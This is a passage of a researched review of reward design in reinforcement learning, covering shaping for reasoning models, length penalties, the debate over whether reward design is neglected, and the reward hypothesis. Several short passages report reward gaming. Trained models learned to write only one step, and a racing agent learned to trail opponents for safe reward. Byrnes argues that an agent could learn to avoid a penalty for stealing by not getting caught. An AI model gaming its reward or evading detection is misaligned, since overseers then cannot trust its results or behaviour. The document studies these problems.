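They replaced the sum with the lowest score, which is 0.3 with or without the introduction. With this change, training on step scores matched training on checked answers in about 30% as many training steps. The best model based on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which also had its final answers checked on a tenth of the problems, averaged 53.3% on five mathematics benchmarks.

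Using the minimum doesn't guarantee policy invariance either. A response that stops before its first difficult step can have a high minimum without reaching an answer, and a correct solution can score low because one step was underrated. Cheng and colleagues also observed models that learned to write only one step, or none.

A potential-based version would reward each step for the change in the estimated chance of reaching a correct answer. If the estimate stays at 0.5 through five introductory steps, those steps get no reward. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) describes a related method, Process Reward Learning, which derives an ideal step reward equal to the step's advantage, or how much better the step is than the policy's average choice. Shaping with the true value function as the potential gives the same quantity when each step fully determines the next state, as when a model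 adds a token to a text.

Researchers often depart from the exact formula for potential-based shaping. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) uses it as a model for what good step rewards should look like, and claims no formal guarantee because the true values are unknown. Unknown values alone wouldn't void the guarantee, which holds for any bounded potential.

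*SHAPE* (2026) deliberately changes the formula by using a discount factor that falls as a step gets longer. If the potential is 0.8 before and after a long step with a factor of 0.9, the step earns 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.8 = −0.08. These losses don't cancel later, so training favors brevity. The paper acknowledges that this can change the original policy, but proves that correct solutions still earn more than incorrect ones.

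### Length penalties

Training a model to reason tends to make its responses longer and more expensive. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) gives a standard remedy, where $L$ is the number of tokens and $c$ a small constant:

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 - cL & \text{if the answer is correct}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

This reward isn't policy-invariant, because it distinguishes between correct answers that were equally good before. But if $cL$ is below 1 for the shortest correct response, the best policy is to give that response, so the reward meets the weaker condition that every policy that is optimal with the penalty is also optimal without it.

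A real model can't always find a correct response, and its accuracy may depend on how long it reasons. Suppose it is right 60% of the time with 1,000 tokens and 70% with 4,000, and $c$ is 0.0001. The short responses earn 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 on average and the long ones 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, so the less accurate option earns more because of the penalty. *Think Dense, Not Long* reports that simply combining a length penalty with a reward for correctness often makes performance worse.

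But a penalty can also improve accuracy. In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026) trained three models with penalties of different strengths. On problems from the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, the best penalised version of one model was right 24.7% of the time, using about 6,600 tokens per response. Without a penalty, the model was right 19.5% of the time, using over 12,000. As responses grew longer, the model's most frequent answer was correct on more problems, but its individual answers varied more. The comparison is between the best of several penalties and a single unpenalised run, and a second model did about as well without a penalty.

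*DLER* (2025), from NVIDIA, attributes the loss of accuracy to the training algorithm rather than the penalty. Its penalty simply cuts off responses that exceed a length limit. With changes to the algorithm, such as a different way of normalising rewards, it shortened responses by more than 70% and was more accurate than earlier methods.

*Length Value Model* (2026) turns predictions about length into a potential, which gives the model feedback at every token. The paper recommends keeping this potential fixed during training because the 1999 theorem doesn't directly cover a changing potential, although Devlin and Kudenko's extension can. But shaping that preserves the optimal policies can't make a short correct answer better than a long one if both earn the same task reward, so a developer who wants shorter answers has to include length in the task reward.

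## 2021 to 2026: the argument that reward design has been neglected

A developer who adds a length penalty to the reward has decided that a short correct answer is better than a long one. Since 2021, several researchers have argued that reinforcement learning pays too little attention to decisions about rewards, but they don't all mean the same decisions.

In *Reward Function Design in Reinforcement Learning*, Eschmann (2021) makes the broadest case that reward design has been neglected. Eschmann argues that mainstream research had been preoccupied with learning algorithms and had treated the reward signal "as given and not subject to change", and that researchers should return to the reward now that the algorithms had matured. The chapter covers shaping, curiosity and other intrinsic motivation, so the argument applies to both the task reward and any reward a designer adds to it.

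Knox and colleagues limit "reward design", in a footnote to their review of driving rewards, to specifying the task reward, normally by hand, before anyone adds shaping. They write that the correct task reward is rarely clear in practice, yet treatments of reinforcement learning often assume that it is given. More research on shaping would not solve this problem. Knox and colleagues also looked for research on how to measure whether a reward function serves the people it affects, such as passengers, pedestrians and regulators, and found none.

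*The Reward Problem* (Mathewson, 2024), a workshop paper from Google DeepMind, separates the question of how an agent should maximise a reward it already has from the question of how people turn a loose idea of good behaviour into a reward. Researchers often treat the two as one, and Mathewson thinks the second has had "not nearly enough" time and energy. Mathewson worries that reinforcement learning won't work in the real world if someone has to program a reward before an agent can enter each new environment, and would therefore rather learn rewards from large collections of human judgements than have people write more of them by hand.

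The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes has called for a new field devoted to reward functions. In the accompanying post, *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes asks which rewards, if any, would produce agents that don't ruthlessly seek power. Almost every reward function in the literature depends only on outward behaviour and the state of the world. If such a function penalises stealing, an agent can avoid the penalty by not getting caught, and Byrnes expects a capable agent to learn this. Curiosity bonuses are a rare exception. Byrnes is asking for a kind of reward function that hardly anyone has studied, rather than more work on the usual kinds.

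In August 2026, Bahrpeyma complained that researchers have neglected the information agents learn from. The complaint is mainly about shaping, which Knox and colleagues set aside.

### Fixed rewards, short chapters and unexamined practice

These complaints contain three independent factual claims: papers on algorithms hold the reward fixed, textbooks and courses give reward design little space, and hardly anyone examines how designers choose rewards.

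Papers on algorithms usually hold the reward fixed. The Atari and locomotion benchmarks supply a reward with each task, and Yu and colleagues write that research environments typically provide one. Mathewson points out that the pole-balancing task has a similar reward in its original program and in Gymnasium, a current software library. In both, the agent does better the longer the pole stays up.

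But some of the best-known projects did work on their rewards. Mathewson describes how a team at Sony trained an agent to beat champion players of the racing game Gran Turismo. The team first rewarded progress around the track. The agent could then learn to stay behind a fast opponent and still collect that reward without risking a collision, so the team added a reward for overtaking. They reported such changes in detail. The team behind the Go program AlphaGo described its reward in only two sentences, as 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at every other step. Even this reward required a choice, because Go's rule sets disagree about the result in rare positions. The developers used a set of rules that a computer can score.

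The usual evidence about how reward design is taught comes from Knox and colleagues, who report that the standard textbook, by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, has "merely 4 paragraphs" on reward design in the absence of a known performance metric. The book's full section on designing reward signals is longer than that, with a dozen paragraphs over about three pages, and includes sparse rewards, Skinner's shaping, inverse reinforcement learning and automated searches for a good reward. This is still under 1% of a book of more than 470 pages, and it comes in the last chapter, among topics that Sutton and Barto consider important but beyond the book's scope.

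Sutton and Barto's textbook also gives little space to other parts of setting up a task. They write that choosing how to represent states and actions is more art than science, and that their main subject is how to learn once those choices have been made. The book may therefore say little about reward design because it is about learning algorithms, since Sutton and Barto call designing a reward a critical part of any application.

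Other teaching material varies in how it covers reward design. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, has a section on reward functions and describes them as a crucial aspect of the problem. O'Reilly's *Rewards*, a self-described "short chapter" in the textbook *Foundations of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gives advice on the size and frequency of rewards and how agents might exploit them. Abel and Herrmann's *Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a set of slides for a University of Edinburgh course, covers the reward hypothesis, inverse reinforcement learning, shaping and learning from human feedback in one lecture. An open textbook from the University of Queensland has a chapter on shaping, in which students design potential functions and compare shaping with initial Q-values. Shaping is reward design in Eschmann's sense but not in the sense of Knox and colleagues, because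 it starts from a task reward that someone has already chosen.

Five examples are too few to show what most students learn. Page counts are also a poor measure of neglect. Algorithms come with proofs and pseudocode, which fill pages, while advice on choosing a reward for a household robot might fit on one page because nobody knows much more. That would suggest, though, that research on reward design is missing too.

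When Knox and colleagues wrote their driving review, they found no formal account of how designers judge a reward function. People in the field already knew the process was informal. Sutton and Barto describe it as trial and error, and Mathewson quotes a similar 2007 remark by the neuroscientist Kenji Doya. The driving review and later practitioner studies have examined the process on a small scale.

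*Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey of rewards for training models to write, repair and test code, still calls for explicit reporting of reward design. It omits papers that use a standard reward without analysing it. That is reasonable in a survey of methods, but finding out how often researchers take the reward as given would require counting those papers.

### Why researchers take the reward as given

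The mathematics of reinforcement learning encourages researchers to neglect reward design. A Markov decision process includes a reward function, so a theorem or algorithm for these processes applies only after someone has chosen that function. Sutton and Barto place the calculation of the reward outside the agent, arguing that it defines the task and that the agent must not be able to change it at will. In practice, this leaves the choice to whoever builds the environment. Mathewson has heard researchers reply that designing reward functions is "not our problem", and asks whose problem it is.

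Fixed rewards also make it possible to compare algorithms. If a team changes both its algorithm and its reward and its robot walks faster, nobody can tell which change helped. Mathewson concedes this. Researchers can judge every agent by the same standard if the reward belongs to the environment, but not if each agent computes its own.

Some researchers hold that any reward will do for studying algorithms, or that the field should begin with simple, well-understood rewards. Mathewson answers that testing an algorithm on rewards that researchers wrote can't show that it works with every reward, and that toy problems distract from the harder task of satisfying human preferences. Booth and colleagues' experiments give some support to the first point, since the rewards that suited one algorithm in their grid were often poor for another.

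Booth and colleagues recommend that papers report two rewards, one for training agents and one for scoring the finished agents. Only the scoring reward would have to stay fixed. But a team with more computing power could try more training rewards, and its algorithm might look better for that reason alone. Fixing the training reward as well avoids this problem, though it may favour whichever algorithm that reward suits.

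### Can a reward express every goal?

The reward hypothesis seems to give researchers another reason to leave reward design to others. If every goal amounts to maximising a sum of rewards, a general method for maximising rewards will serve any goal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) adds a definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. Together, the hypothesis and this definition imply that solving reinforcement learning would be enough to build AI.

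Whether the hypothesis is true depends on what "goal" and "reward" mean. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward (Extended Abstract)*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues proved that some tasks have no suitable reward that depends only on the current state, the action and the next state.

In one of their examples, an agent walks through two rooms, each with a red and a green button, and has to press a different colour in each. The state records only which room the agent is in, so the reward for a press can depend only on the room and the colour. Red then green can be best only if red scores at least as high as green in the first room and green scores at least as high as red in the second. Green then red requires the reverse. For both plans to be best, the colours must therefore tie in both rooms, but then pressing red twice is just as good, so the reward does not express the task.

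The difficulty disappears if the state in the second room includes the colour of the first press. The designer can then give a reward of 1 for pressing the other colour. Abel and colleagues provide efficient algorithms that find a suitable reward for a given task and environment or establish that none exists. In the latter case, the designer may need to add information to the state.

They then generated random tasks in small environments, most with four states and three actions. Each task was a set of acceptable policies, and the reward had to make exactly those policies optimal. In nearly every setting they tried, some tasks had no such reward. They conclude that these tasks are not just contrived exceptions. But a random set of policies is unlike most things a designer would want, so the experiment doesn't show how often the problem arises in practice.

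Bowling and colleagues worked out exactly what the hypothesis requires. They describe a goal as a set of preferences between histories, where a history is a sequence of observations and actions, and between gambles over histories. A suitable reward exists if and only if the preferences satisfy five conditions:

- Completeness: given any two options, the designer prefers one or is indifferent. Someone who simply can't compare justice with mercy doesn't satisfy this.
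- Transitivity: preferences don't go round in circles.
- Independence: someone who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin flip between an apple and chocolate to the same flip between a banana and chocolate.
- Continuity: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the difference in their value by a factor between 0 and 1, which depends only on that step.

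The first four come from the theory of expected utility that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed. The fifth is new, and it allows the value $u$ of a history to take the form of a discounted sum of rewards:

$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

Here $t \cdot h$ is the history $h$ with step $t$ in front of it. The theorem allows the discount $\gamma(t)$ to differ from step to step, whereas most systems use a single discount factor.

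The button task violates the fifth condition. In the second room, green is better than red after a red press, but worse after a green press. A factor between 0 and 1 can shrink or remove a difference, but can't reverse it. Without the fifth condition, a designer could still reward each step by the amount it adds to the value of the whole history, but computing that reward might require remembering everything that had happened.

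Continuity also restricts which preferences a reward function can express. Suppose a carmaker would not accept any added risk of death, however small, to save a passenger one minute. Then no gamble between a faster trip and a fatal crash is exactly as good as arriving a minute late, so no reward function can express the carmaker's preferences. Knox and colleagues used such break-even gambles to calculate how many crashes would be acceptable under each driving reward.

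*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) counts the reward hypothesis among its dogmas and warns that designers accept the restrictions these dogmas impose without noticing them. One restriction is that a reward function can't represent values that someone considers impossible to compare or to measure on one scale. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) replies to a paper in which Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton argued that maximising reward could account for intelligence. That paper treated methods with several separate objectives as solutions for special cases. The reply disputes this and argues against relying on a single number.

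Even where the hypothesis holds, it implies only that a suitable reward exists. Mathewson notes that finding one may be intractable, and that the reward may be so sparse that an agent never reaches a rewarding state. Abel and colleagues' algorithms can find one, but they need a full description of the environment and the task, with the task given, for example, as a list of acceptable policies. The hypothesis is therefore a weak reason to leave reward design to someone else.

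### "What", not "how"

Sutton and Barto's one firm piece of advice about rewards is that they should specify what the designer wants the agent to achieve, not how to achieve it. They would reward a chess program only for winning, not for taking pieces. Knowledge about how to play belongs in the program's initial policy or initial values. Knox and colleagues, who found nearly the same advice in Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard AI textbook, endorse it and ask designers to justify any exceptions.

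Strict followers of this advice will often end up with a sparse reward, which designers rarely use in practice, as Booth and colleagues observe.

Potential-based shaping conflicts less than it seems to with Sutton and Barto's advice to keep knowledge about how to reach the goal out of the reward. Wiewiora's theorem shows that a potential affects a table of Q-values in the same way as a set of starting values, which is one of the places where Sutton and Barto suggest putting such knowledge. For a learner that calculates values from adjustable weights, they suggest adding a fixed guess to the result and training only the weights, which can match shaping in the same way. Their advice applies more strongly to added rewards that can change the best policy, such as a bonus for every captured piece.

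It can also be hard to tell "what" from "how". In one of the textbook's examples, a robot arm moves objects and receives a small penalty for jerky movements. Smoothness is part of the goal if jerks wear out the motors, but the penalty is a hint about method if the designer merely expects a smooth arm to drop fewer objects. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary is unclear when nobody has stated the true objective, as in driving. A penalty for leaving the centre of the lane could be part of the goal or a hint about method.

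Near the end of their book, Sutton and Barto discuss experiments by Singh, Sorg and their colleagues and conclude that an agent's goal should not always be the same as its designer's. The rule that a reward should specify what to achieve, not how to achieve it, is therefore sound advice for the reward used to evaluate the finished agent, but a limited learner may do better with a training reward that breaks this rule.

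### The research that already exists

An obvious objection to the claim of neglect is that there is a great deal of research on rewards, including theory and experiments on shaping, inverse reinforcement learning, learning from preferences and intrinsic motivation. Yu and colleagues classify more than 40 papers by the reward's source (people or AI models), its type (intrinsic or tied to the task) and what it is learned from (demonstrations, goals or preferences). The field's main conferences also accept such work. Devidze's thesis draws on papers about reward design from NeurIPS in 2021 and 2022 and from AAMAS, a conference on software agents, in 2024.

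General surveys of reward design are more recent, with reviews appearing in 2024. In 2025, Yu and colleagues wrote that existing surveys were often confined to areas such as inverse reinforcement learning or learning from human feedback. This may explain part of the disagreement. Someone who studies how to infer rewards from demonstrations may not see a paper on potential functions as part of the same subject, so the subject can look smaller than it is.

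The reply works best against the broad complaint. Eschmann also wrote in 2021, before reward models became a routine part of training language models, so a description that was fair for the 2010s may no longer be accurate. Bahrpeyma's survey compares twelve families of methods for adapting rewards or related guidance during training. That is more than one would expect for a neglected subject, although a family can contain only a few papers.

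The existing research does much less to address the argument made by Knox and colleagues. Shaping adds to a task reward that someone else has already chosen, and work on learning rewards from data doesn't explain how an engineer should write or check one by hand. The existing research doesn't address Byrnes's argument either, unless the rewards depend on more than outward behaviour.

Most of the people who complain that reward design has been neglected are introducing their own work on rewards. Authors commonly begin by describing a gap that their paper will fill, and Yu and colleagues do so even while describing a large literature. They may still be right, but several papers making the same complaint in their introductions are not independent evidence for it.

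### Counting papers

Counts of papers or citations could test the claim about how researchers divide their effort. *Exploring the Landscapes and Emerging Trends of Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses publication data to trace the field from 1990 to 2020. But as of December 2026, there seems to be no published count that separates work on rewards from work on algorithms. The claim that researchers have put too little effort into rewards therefore rests on the judgement of those who make it.

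Anyone making such a count would have to decide how to classify papers that fit both categories. Bahrpeyma cites three well-known papers on exploration bonuses, by Bellemare, Pathak, Burda and their colleagues, among the advances in how agents learn, many of which leave the task reward fixed. A few paragraphs later, Bahrpeyma cites the same three papers as examples of reward signals that change during training. Both descriptions are correct, because an exploration bonus changes the reward the agent trains on but not the task reward. Intrinsic motivation is a large area of research, so this decision could noticeably change the count.
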